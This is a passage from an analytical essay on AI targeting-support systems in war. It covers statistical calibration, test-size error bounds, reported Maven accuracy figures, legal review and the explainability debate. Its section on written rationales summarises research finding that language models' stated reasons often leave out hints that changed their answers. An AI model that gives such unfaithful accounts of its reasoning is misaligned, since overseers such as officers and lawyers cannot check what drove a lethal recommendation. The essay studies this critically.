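The threshold may also change. The ICRC report describes possible threat-assessment tools that would adjust their own thresholds to circumstances such as the time of day or how close friendly forces are. This makes some sense, since the doubt that a commander may reasonably accept also varies with the circumstances. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that treating the required certainty as a single threshold does not reflect how forces choose targets. But if the software adjusts the threshold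 without the officer's knowledge, a "yes" at night may mean something different from a "yes" the next morning.

### Near misses and near certainties

A building that barely passes the threshold gets the same "yes" as one that passes easily. Suppose the looser threshold in the invented figures is a score of 0.80 and the stricter one is 0.85. In the first town, 120 of the 130 buildings that score above 0.85 are military objectives, but only 60 of the 148 that score between 0.80 and 0.85 are. Under the looser threshold, both groups get a "yes", so the commander can't tell from the answer which group a building is in.

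The 65 per cent figure for the looser threshold is an average of two groups, one in which 92 per cent of the labels are right and one in which about 41 per cent are. If the officer's house scored 0.83, it is in the second group, where most of the marked buildings are civilian.

An officer who saw the scores could approve the strongest cases sooner and hold back the weakest for more surveillance. An officer who sees only the labels has to treat all 278 alike, and so will trust some too little and others too much.

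### When a displayed percentage can be trusted

Showing the score would help, but a score of 0.83 looks like an 83 per cent chance that the building is a military objective, and in the example the chance is about half that. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 92 per cent of the buildings it scores at 0.92 are military objectives, and the same match holds for its other scores. Developers can often correct a system's raw scores by comparing them with cases where they know the answer. The correction is valid for buildings like those in the comparison.

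Suppose developers calibrate the system in the first town, and the screen there shows "92%" beside a building. The odds are 92 to 8 that the building is a military objective. Then the unit moves to the second town, where military objectives are a tenth as common. If the buildings are otherwise alike in the system's data, it will still show "92%" for the same patterns, but the true figure will be about 53 per cent. The error is not a software fault. It arises because the percentage was calibrated to the first town's base rate, which is too high for the second.

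New conditions can make a system's answers even less reliable. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article from December 2021, reports a test of an experimental American target-recognition program. Testers first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When they switched to a sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said it was nevertheless "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the training data. An officer watching the program's output would have seen high confidence throughout, although one experimental program from 2021 shows little about how well current systems perform.

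Calibration can also deteriorate while a system is in use. An enemy who learns what the software looks for will change its behaviour, for example by parking lorries somewhere else. Viveros Álvarez warns that advertised success rates can mislead because they fluctuate when systems keep learning from changing data. RUSI found no indication of a process for correcting the Lavender model during operations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that users tend to trust statistical inferences more than they should, and may not be able to tell that an inference is unreliable when they use it.

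A calibrated system isn't necessarily useful. A program that gave every building in the first town a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, since 2 per cent of the buildings are military objectives, but it would not help anyone find them. The officer needs scores that are calibrated and that also distinguish likely military objectives from other buildings.

### Can a statistic justify striking one house?

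Some people would object to the whole calculation because they think a figure about thousands of buildings, however high, cannot justify destroying this one. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem that arises in court.

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with a thousand spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organiser sues one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. It is slightly more likely than not that he got in without paying, which is normally enough for a civil court. Yet it seems unjust to find against him, and the same argument would work against each of the 499 who paid.

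Philosophers disagree about what is missing. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the court lacks evidence with a suitable causal connection to what this particular man did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), discuss whether the evidence is "sensitive", meaning that it would probably have been different had the facts been different. A witness who says she saw the man climb the fence would probably not have said so if he had come in through the gate, but the ticket count would have been the same either way.

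An officer who bombed a house only because most buildings in the district were military would be in the organiser's position. A classifier's label is better evidence, because the system used data about this house and, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, rarely labels a civilian building as military. But that rate describes civilian buildings in general. Whether the label is sensitive in the case of this house depends on what the system responded to. If it responded to a military antenna and lorries arriving every night, it would probably have labelled an ordinary family home as civilian. If it responded mainly to the district, or to phone calls between the residents and their neighbours, it might have labelled the house as military whoever lived there.

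According to the ICRC report, an American data-analysis system called SKYNET gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to al-Qaeda, higher than it gave many actual members. It relied on his location and phone use. A reporter who covers an armed group has to visit and call its members, so his data would have looked much the same whether he had joined the group or was writing about it. An officer using a black box cannot tell whether a label has this defect.

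The usual reply is that all intelligence is probabilistic. A commander believes a scout because scouts with a clear view are usually right, and an image analyst recognises a command post because earlier ones looked similar. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence seemingly about one individual also depends on generalisations. If statistical support could never be enough, no commander could lawfully attack anything at a distance. An officer who refused to look at error rates would also know less. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss, an American intelligence officer, argues that decision-makers need to understand intelligence analysis better to comply with the law, including when they determine whether a target is a military objective.

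This reply is right that a rate over many cases is evidence about a single case. An officer who knows only that a house belongs to a group in which 92 per cent are military objectives has much more reason to believe that it is one than if the figure were 15 per cent. Ignoring that difference just because both figures are statistics would be perverse.

But the reply doesn't show that the rate is enough. Any house belongs to many groups, and the rate may be different in each. Suppose that 178 of the 278 marked buildings in the first town are warehouses, garages and workshops, and 150 of those are military objectives. The other 100 are houses, and 30 of those are military objectives. The system's "yes" is then right about 65 per cent of the time overall, but about 84 per cent for the warehouses, garages and workshops and 30 per cent for the houses. The overall figure is accurate, but it would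 badly mislead an officer looking at a house.

The rate also leaves out any information the system did not use. If the drone video shows children's clothes on a washing line, the officer has evidence about this house that an average over 10,000 buildings does not include. The comparison with a scout is weaker here too, because the commander can usually ask a scout what she saw.

The comparison with a court has its limits. In the rodeo case, the organiser or the spectator stands to lose only the price of a ticket. An officer who refuses a strike may leave a rocket crew free to fire again, which is a reason to accept some uncertainty in war. But a wrong strike may kill a family. Because the stakes are high on both sides, the officer has reason to look for evidence about the particular house whenever there is time.

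*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), which examines how soldiers identify civilians, distinguishes whether an identification is accurate from whether the soldier is justified in believing it. An officer in the second town who strikes a house on the label alone has about a 15 per cent chance of hitting a military objective. If the house turns out to be a command post, the identification was accurate, but the officer still wasn't justified in believing it.

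### What should appear beside the answer

The officer needs at least the base rate, the system's error rates under current conditions, the score and the date of the data.

The base rate will be an estimate, often a rough one. Intelligence staff may know only that a town probably contains between 20 and 200 military objectives. Even that range would help, because it implies that between 15 and 65 per cent of the example system's "yes" answers are correct, so the label alone is weak support for a strike. The number of "yes" answers offers a rough check. If the false-positive rate is 1 per cent, the system would mark about 100 of 10,000 buildings in a town with no military objectives, so a commander whose map shows 118 marked buildings should be wary of planning to strike them all.

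The error rates must be specific to this type of building, sensor and area, and someone must have established them before the system went into use. An overall rate from a test range in another country may be a poor guide to how often the system errs on houses at the edge of this town.

The score should appear with the threshold, so that the officer can see whether the house passed narrowly, and with the place and date of the last calibration check. The ICRC report notes, however, that no single measure can express different kinds of uncertainty, and that there are generally no accepted standards for conveying them to the user. For example, a system may detect a transmitter with high confidence but identify which of two adjoining houses it is in with much less.

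The date matters because a military objective can stop being one within hours. According to an article in JUSTICE, a magazine for Jewish lawyers and jurists, commanders in the Israeli military must consider the underlying sensor data, the timestamps on the imagery and the intercepted communications when evaluating a possible target. If the newest picture of the house is twelve days old, even a well-calibrated 92 per cent is the probability that the house was a military objective then. The signals unit may have left since, and a family may have moved back in.

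## What must be established before the system is used

An officer can know how often the system is wrong about houses only if someone has measured it. That work falls to the developers and testers, the lawyers who review the system, and the headquarters that decides where to use it. They may have months for it, far longer than the minutes an officer may have.

### Testing on buildings whose status is known

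The testers need labelled cases, which are buildings already established as civilian or military by other means. These buildings must not be in the system's training data, and the testers must set the system's threshold before the test. They then run the system on the buildings and count its errors.

Suppose it makes no mistakes on 50 civilian buildings. A system that wrongly marks 5 per cent of civilian buildings would still get through that test about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is weaker than it looks. In general, if the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how high *p* could be before that chance fell to 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

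95 per cent upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1 per cent therefore requires testing the system on about 300 civilian buildings without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000. An armed force may well need the stricter figure. In the invented town with 20 military objectives among 10,000 buildings, only about 15 per cent of the "yes" answers were correct at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, whereas about 64 per cent would be correct at 0.1 per cent.

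Any mistake in the test raises the bound.

| Civilian buildings tested | Wrong "yes" answers | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | about 6% |
| 300 | 0 | about 1% |
| 300 | 1 | about 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | about 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | about 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 3 | about 0.26% |

The "95 per cent" means that a system with a true error rate of 1 per cent would get through 300 cases without an error about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a system with a clean result is good enough. If a contractor separately tested twenty systems with that error rate, each on its own 300 buildings, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be about 64 per cent. An armed force that sees only the passing result will be misled, so it should keep the test cases to itself and record every attempt.

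The test cases must also be independent. Three hundred frames of drone video showing the same ten houses are closer to ten cases than to 300, and ten cases without an error still leave an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the error rate. Houses in one village may not be fully independent cases either, if they have the same style of roof and the same telephone mast nearby.

A result for buildings in general also establishes little about houses. If only 60 of the 300 civilian buildings were houses, the upper bound for houses is about 5 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent separately for four types of building, in summer and winter, with two kinds of sensor, a force would need sixteen sets of 300, or 4,800 civilian buildings. It would also need to test the system on real military objectives to measure how many it misses.

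In a war zone, the labels may be the hardest part of the test. If they come from the analysts whose past decisions trained the system, the test measures agreement with those analysts, including their mistakes. Testing on buildings whose status nobody disputes, such as a large block of flats, would make the system look more accurate than it is, because it is least likely to get these wrong. The testers should draw a random sample from the kind of area where the force will use the system, and keep a separate collection of difficult cases, such as a clinic with a radio mast or a farm with heavy vehicles. The difficult cases show how the system fails, but adding them to the random sample would distort the estimate of how often it fails.

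An army at war may be unable to check the status of 4,800 buildings, but if it checks only 100 cases and finds that the system made no errors, it can still truthfully claim an error rate below about 3 per cent and let the commander decide how much weight that deserves. Few armies have tested their human analysts this way either. A fair comparison would test the analysts on the same cases, since theirs is the process the system would replace.

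The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, sets policy for AI in national security. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it calls for standard ways of testing, evaluating, verifying and validating high-security AI systems. Such a standard would help the officer most if it required error rates by type of target and condition, because a single accuracy figure does not show how errors vary with either.

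### The public figures for Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System, began in 2017 with software that recognises objects in drone video. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that a week into its first combat trials, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. People now usually quote a lower figure from Bloomberg, which reported in February 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven's accuracy reportedly fell below 30 per cent.

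These numbers are more than two and a half years old, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones, though it now depends on the system much more. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven Smart System a formal programme of record, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The current version may be far better than the one Bloomberg described, but outsiders have no figures to check this.

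Even when they were new, the figures lacked the information an officer approving a strike would most want. If 60 per cent is the share of real tanks that Maven found, it doesn't show how often Maven mistook a tractor for a tank. Recognising a tank is also easier than deciding that a family house contains a command post, so the 60 per cent can't simply be applied to the officer's label.

The more useful comparison, with people, gives commanders a reason to have an analyst check Maven's detections, but not necessarily to stop using Maven. Software that examines a thousand images while an analyst examines ten may find more tanks, even with a lower success rate per image. The figure for snow matters more for a commander's decision, because an average over all weather would have led a unit fighting in winter to expect about twice the performance it would get.

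### Why results fail to carry over

The 3 ÷ *n* bound is valid only for buildings like those in the test. If the surroundings, the enemy or the software changes, the bound may no longer hold, and the formula cannot show how far off it is.

In Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), Jack Shanahan, the director of the Maven programme, explained that the region where his team first deployed the software differed from the training data. There might be more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in the training videos. He said the software still worked, but his team needed to refine it during the first five days. Refining it was probably sensible, though it means the unit is no longer using the version that was tested.

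Weather can change what the sensor records even when the building stays the same. Snow covers tyre tracks and blurs the outline of a vehicle, and dust or low cloud can hide details the classifier relied on. Tests in one season are therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform in the next. A buyer who sees only the average test result may not learn which season the testers used.

An adapting enemy causes a different kind of problem because, unlike test buildings, it deliberately changes in response to the system. An enemy who works out that strikes follow certain antennas can put them on ordinary houses, and will keep doing so for as long as it works. A 1 per cent false-positive rate measured on unaltered houses does not apply to houses that someone has altered to fool the system. An opponent may also tamper with the data from which the system learns, which Blanchard and Bruun list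 among the known weaknesses of military AI.

Software updates are easier to control, since the armed force or its supplier decides when to make them. A retrained model can be better on average but worse on houses. The only way to find out is to test it again, preferably on new cases, because developers who keep using the same 300 buildings will gradually fit the system to them. A force may also have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites the termination of the AI company Anthropic's contract with the American government in February 2026. A unit that lost its model in this way could not assume that the replacement would make the same mistakes.

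One precaution is to run the system in a new area for some weeks without acting on its answers, while analysts establish the status of a random sample of the buildings it has examined. If they find 300 civilian houses and the system has marked none of them, the unit has an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the share of civilian houses the system wrongly marks in that area. The checks should continue after the system goes into use because, as Blanchard and Bruun warn, AI can fail in ways users barely notice, sometimes until it has done serious harm. Analysts need to check some marked buildings before any strike, since bombing a house may destroy the evidence that it was civilian.

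### Does a decision-support system need a legal review?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review, but it is unsettled whether software that recommends targets to an officer does. Blanchard and Bruun note that neither states nor experts have addressed this question systematically.

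The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a broad view of which decision-support systems need review. As Blanchard and Bruun summarise it, a system built into a weapon platform is a means of warfare, and a system that influences how forces use their weapons is a method of warfare. On this view, the officer's software would need a review as a method of warfare, because its labels affect which houses the aircraft attacks.

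The main difficulty with this view is deciding which tools need legal review. Maps, weather forecasts and binoculars also influence how forces use weapons, and few people would want a lawyer to review each of them as a method of warfare. One could also argue that software which only informs a person does not attack anyone, so the law should regulate only the attack. Similarly, counter-drone guidance that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 spares systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. But that guidance concerns defence against drones, and a sensor that reports an object in the sky does much less than software that labels a house a military objective.

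Whether the software must be reviewed probably depends on what it does. A map helps an officer find a house, but it does not classify the house as something the officer may attack. When a force builds its targeting around such classifications and approves them in large numbers, the software is part of how it fights, which is what "method of warfare" ordinarily means. The binoculars argument is a good reason to limit the review to software that classifies or recommends targets, but not to exempt that software as well. A state that disagrees can review the system voluntarily, and it will need most of the same information to instruct its commanders.

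A useful review would set conditions on the system's use. Reviewers might find no legal obstacle to using a system on armoured vehicles in open desert but conclude that nobody has tested it well enough for use on houses in towns. To reach such a conclusion, they need test results broken down by type of target and environment.

Reviewers also have to decide what to do when the model changes. The Cove proposes that the Australian forces conduct a new Article 36 review when someone updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. Requiring a full review for every small correction could discourage suppliers from fixing faults. A workable rule might require repeating the tests after every change, but a new review only when the purpose, the type of target or the error rates change materially.

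### Rules on human judgement

Governments have written separate rules, mostly for autonomous weapons, on how much human judgement an attack requires. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Those who authorise or operate these systems must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

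The directive may cover some decision-support software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator, so it would probably cover the targeting software in a missile battery. It probably does not cover the officer's software, which combines intelligence from many sources and is not part of any particular weapon.

This may change. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and to review it every year after that. In late July, Just Security, a law and policy forum, described the update as still pending, and public sources do not make clear whether a new text has followed. Just Security calls for clearer categories, because people confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous systems. CSIS calls for a wider definition of an autonomous weapon that would include both the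 drones and the software commanding them. But even this definition covers only software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so it would exclude a system that waits for an officer's approval, however routine that approval had become.

Two other American documents bear more directly on the officer's decision. The Pentagon's AI strategy was one of a set of memoranda dated 9 January 2026, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as an "AI-first" programme at wartime speed. The strategy applies to military AI generally, including decision support. It emphasises removing barriers to deployment and permitting any lawful use. The law of armed conflict still applies, but the requirement of lawful use does not specify how many houses a tester should check, and pressure for speed makes it harder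 to check many.

The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the text. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor it, whereas humans initiate them now. The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That is compatible with the chapter if the Pentagon has not yet adopted the practice it foresees, but officers trained on the chapter may reasonably question how long the present practice will last.

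The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) apply to all AI in the department and the armed forces, from research to retirement, and expressly cover tools that support commanders' decisions. At each stage of its life, a system must have an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, who answers for it during that stage. The policy also requires robust testing, reliable performance in well-defined uses and a traceable relationship between inputs and outputs. A black-box system might have trouble meeting the last requirement.

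When responsibility for a system passes from one Accountable Officer to another, such as when the system moves from acquisition into service, the first officer must document its risks and limitations and pass them on. The policy does not expressly require anyone to give the same information to the commander looking at a red outline, although users must receive training and support that match the risk. The policy's paragraph on Article 36 legal review concerns AI in weapon systems and tells staff to seek legal advice on whether and when a review is necessary, so it does not settle the dispute over whether decision-support systems need one.

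Critics in Australia think the policy needs more detail. The Cove describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation from an ally's model, which displays a confidence of 0.94. It finds no published Australian standard for that decision, and adds that commanders in a coalition may in practice follow whichever standard the partner built into the tool. The British rule requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but both leave "appropriate" open to interpretation. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* warns of automation bias. Naming an accountable official will not prevent this bias unless that official also gives operators the information and time to disagree.

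The United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have so far concerned autonomous weapons. The 1980 treaty has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. In October, 163 states had called for such negotiations. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and that delegates replaced "negotiate" with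 "develop" after some delegations objected.

Whatever the experts produce may not apply to the case of the house. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the talks cover weapons that attack without anyone approving the strike, and here an officer approves it. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments: bring decision-support systems into the existing talks, start a separate process for them, or take no special approach. The first option would draw on ten years of work on human control, but it would also add a second subject of dispute between states that already disagree about autonomous weapons.

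### What should reach the commander

Neither the test report nor the legal review is much use to the officer if it stays with the programme office. A commander cannot read 200 pages before approving a strike, but can learn a single page before the first shift and have it at hand afterwards. For the system that marked the house, such a page might contain the following, with invented details:

- Where testers tried it: version 6.2, last May, on 640 civilian houses in two towns in this province, using daytime drone video. It wrongly marked two of them, so the 95 per cent upper bound on its false-positive rate for such houses is about 1 per cent.
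- How it fails: it tends to mark houses with farm machinery in the yard or a telephone mast next door, and it misses command posts whose staff communicate by cable. Its score is usually no lower when it is wrong.
- When not to use it: in snow or heavy dust, at night, on blocks of flats, with pictures more than six hours old, or after an update until testers have run the new version.

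## Whether an explanation from the system would help

The officer can learn from a page of test results how often the system is wrong about houses, but not why it marked this one. Many people therefore think the system should provide an explanation. They may mean that the model should be simple enough to read, or that the software should highlight part of a picture, list the reports behind a recommendation or write a rationale. Only some of these show what caused the recommendation, and even a true account of the cause may give the officer little reason to believe the recommendation is correct. For example, if a complete and accurate explanation showed only that the system marked the house because its residents often phone people in the next street, the officer would still have very little evidence that it was a command post.

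### A model simple enough to read

A person can follow some models from beginning to end. The simplest of these add up points. In one invented example, a building needs 6 points for a "yes".

| What the data show | Points |
|---|---|
| Transmitter signals from the building | 4 |
| Lorries arriving at night | 3 |
| Armed men at the gate | 3 |
| Children in the yard this week | −5 |

If the data show a transmitter and lorries at night, the house gets 7 points and a red outline. The points are the whole calculation, so they show everything that caused the answer. The officer can see that the house would have got a "no" without the transmitter, or if someone had recorded children in the yard. The officer then has reason to ask whether anyone looked for children, because the total is the same whether observers saw none or nobody was watching.

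Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, works similarly, except that training sets the points and a formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* describes a study of eight AI methods for targeting, including logistic regression. The study rejected random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, because they provided no way to justify their answers. A person could read any one of the trees but would struggle to follow several hundred together.

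Simple models need structured facts, which something else has to extract from the raw intelligence. If a neural network wrongly detected the transmitter, the points would show how that mistake affected the total, but not why the network made it. Armed forces also want systems that can cope with crowded and changing places, and Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that this demand pushes them towards opaque models.

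### A highlighted part of the picture

Neural networks are usually too large to read in this way, so developers run a second calculation after the network has given its answer. One method covers a small part of the picture with a grey square, runs the network again and records how far the score falls, then repeats this for every other part. The result is a heatmap that colours the parts that mattered most.

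Suppose covering one corner of the roof lowers the house's score from 0.83 to 0.55. The score probably did depend on that corner, although the grey square itself may account for some of the drop, because the training data contains nothing like a roof with a grey square on it. But the heatmap doesn't show whether the network responded to an antenna, a water tank or the shape of a shadow. An officer who sees a red patch over an antenna will naturally assume the network responded to the antenna.

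In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood cites an example published by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which shows a photograph of a dog and two heatmaps from an image-recognition system. The heatmap of the system's evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky looks very similar to the heatmap of its evidence that the animal is a transverse flute.

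For phone records and similar data, a second program can vary the inputs many times, record the resulting scores and fit a simple formula to them. The officer's screen then lists the features with the most weight in the formula. The formula only approximates the original model for inputs close to the case in question, and the approximation may be poor. If the screen attributes 40 per cent of the score to night-time traffic, that figure comes from the formula and may not reflect how the model produced the score.

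### The reports behind the recommendation

A system can also list the intelligence behind its answer, such as drone video, an intercepted call and an informant's report. The software may make this list by recording what it takes in, or by searching for matching reports once it has an answer. The two kinds of list can look identical on the screen, but a list from a later search shows only reports that fit the answer, and the system may never have used some of them.

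Even an accurate list of sources doesn't show how much each report affected the output. Engineers could find out by removing the reports one at a time and running the system again. If the output is still "yes" without the intercepted call, the call wasn't necessary for it. An officer can rarely do this before a strike, so the list explains the output much less completely than the points do. The list's advantage is that every entry refers to something outside the system.

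### A written rationale

A language model can write a paragraph of reasons in seconds. It generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on its training and the input. If a separate classifier scored the house at 0.83, the language model has no access to that calculation and can only write a plausible justification for the result. If the language model produced the answer itself, its stated reasons may still omit the factors that determined it.

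Researchers test for this by planting an influence and checking whether the written reasons mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that defended the choice without mentioning the pattern.

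Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried something similar with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they asked the same questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. Where the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent.

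These models date from early 2025, and later ones may be more or less open about their reasoning. The test also used exam questions, which are very different from targeting decisions. But the testers could spot the omissions only because they had planted the hints themselves. An officer reading the system's rationale for targeting the house wouldn't know what had influenced the recommendation, so they couldn't check for omissions in the same way.

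This matters if software writes the legal justification for a strike. Military Times reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System used Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. The article names no source for this, and the American government had ended its contract with Anthropic in February, so Maven may now use another model. If the report is right, Claude was justifying strikes on targets that a person or a system had already nominated. In the experiments, a hint often changed the model's answer without appearing in its stated reasons. A nomination is a much stronger hint, and a model given the task of justifying a strike has little reason to give arguments against it.

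A drafted justification could still save a lawyer time. Lawyers often start from someone else's draft, and they can check a sentence such as "a signals unit moved into the upper floor on 3 May (report 14)" against the report, whatever caused the model to write it. A sentence such as "available intelligence indicates military use" gives them nothing specific to check, and it could mislead them because it sounds just as much like the work of somebody who has read the reports.

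### Sullivan and Wood on explainability

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues for explanations in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He says the law expects commanders to make a reasonable judgement and an honest determination from the relevant facts. He adds that neural networks work so differently from human thought that no amount of technical knowledge would let a commander follow one. A commander relying on one therefore doesn't know which facts it used or how it weighed them.

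Sullivan applies this to each of the main rules. Without knowing the basis for a recommendation, a commander will find it hard to judge honestly whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. If software has also assessed proportionality, the commander may lose control of that assessment without noticing. Verifying a target is also difficult without knowing why the system identified it as one. Sullivan accepts that AI may well identify some targets more accurately than people do, but he thinks human approval cannot meet the law's standards if the human cannot assess the output.

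He was writing against a change in policy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme on explainable AI in 2016, and NATO's first AI strategy made explainability a principle. NATO's revised strategy kept the principle but set no goals for achieving it, and the American-led 2023 political declaration on military AI leaves it out. Kwik and Van Engers, writing mainly about weapons, had already concluded that using fully opaque AI could violate the law of armed conflict.

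Sullivan's point about verification is a little too strong. An officer can verify the house without knowing why the system marked it, for instance by sending a drone to look. But suppose an analyst mentions an intercepted call that also points to the house. If the system based its label on the same call, an officer who treats the call as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice. To rule this out, the officer needs a record of what the system used.

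Wood thinks explanations are mainly useful to the people who build and repair these systems. He says many autonomous weapons already in service use no AI or only simple AI. A soldier needs to know when an anti-tank munition will work, but not why. While a weapon with opaque AI operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation. Where a person can intervene, a short explanation may omit the factor that causes a mistake, and a full one may take too long to read and require an engineer's training.

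Wood adds that explanations can make matters worse. Armed forces may come to believe that anyone who can read them can operate the system, or may treat explainability as a formality before deployment. He would rather have a handler who has trained with one particular system and knows how it behaves, as a soldier knows a military dog whose mind nobody can inspect. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, including one that means the dog knows there is food nearby. A stranger could not tell them apart, even with a written description of all six.

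The comparison with Buddy works less well for the officer's screen. A handler learns from variations in a dog's behaviour, but the officer sees the same red outline every time and has hardly any behaviour to learn from. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false positives, even if that means missing targets. A headquarters that has loosened the threshold to get more nominations does not fit that assumption.

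Sullivan asks about the basis for striking this house, while Wood asks how the system behaves over many cases. The officer needs to know both. Sullivan and Wood also disagree about whether explanations help the person who has to catch the mistake, and experiments can test that.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment comparing four versions of AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice came either as one combined recommendation or broken down by type of input, with or without a plain-language explanation. When the advice was right, explanations raised the rate at which people followed it from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When it was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one. That second difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are consistent with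 a moderate effect in either direction. Breaking the advice down measurably reduced how often people overrode it when it was wrong.

By these figures, explanations would help the officer little. In the first of the invented towns, the system marked 100 houses, of which 30 were military objectives. If officers behaved like the participants, then without explanations they would approve strikes on about 21 of the 30 military objectives and 42 of the 70 civilian houses. With explanations, they would approve strikes on about 22 military objectives and 44 civilian houses. Roughly a third of the approved strikes would hit military objectives either way, but a study that counted only how often people followed correct advice would show an improvement.

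In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's. They switched to the AI's suggestion about half the time when they were wrong and it was right, and about a third of the time when they were right and it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. People with previous experience of AI were no more likely to switch to correct suggestions (47.1 per cent, against 51.0 per cent for the others).

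Some explanations seem to help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable when it was wrong. The study also found that misleading pictures often persuaded people more than errors in text did, which is a reason to be careful with heatmaps. When the picture and the text conflicted, people were more likely to question the answer. A screen that combined the two into a single case for a strike would hide such conflicts from the commander.

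Sources may help a sceptical reader more than explanations do. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), an earlier study of language models found that explanations could increase reliance, while sources made people better able to reject wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes aids that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves from aids that try to improve their understanding of the system. The second kind could teach an officer a lot about the system without adding anything to what he or she knows about the target.

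The participants in such experiments are not officers deciding on an air strike. Training and the gravity of the decision might make officers more careful, though time pressure could make them less careful. An armed force that wants to rely on explanations should test them with its own officers, and include cases where the system is wrong.

### Getting to know the system

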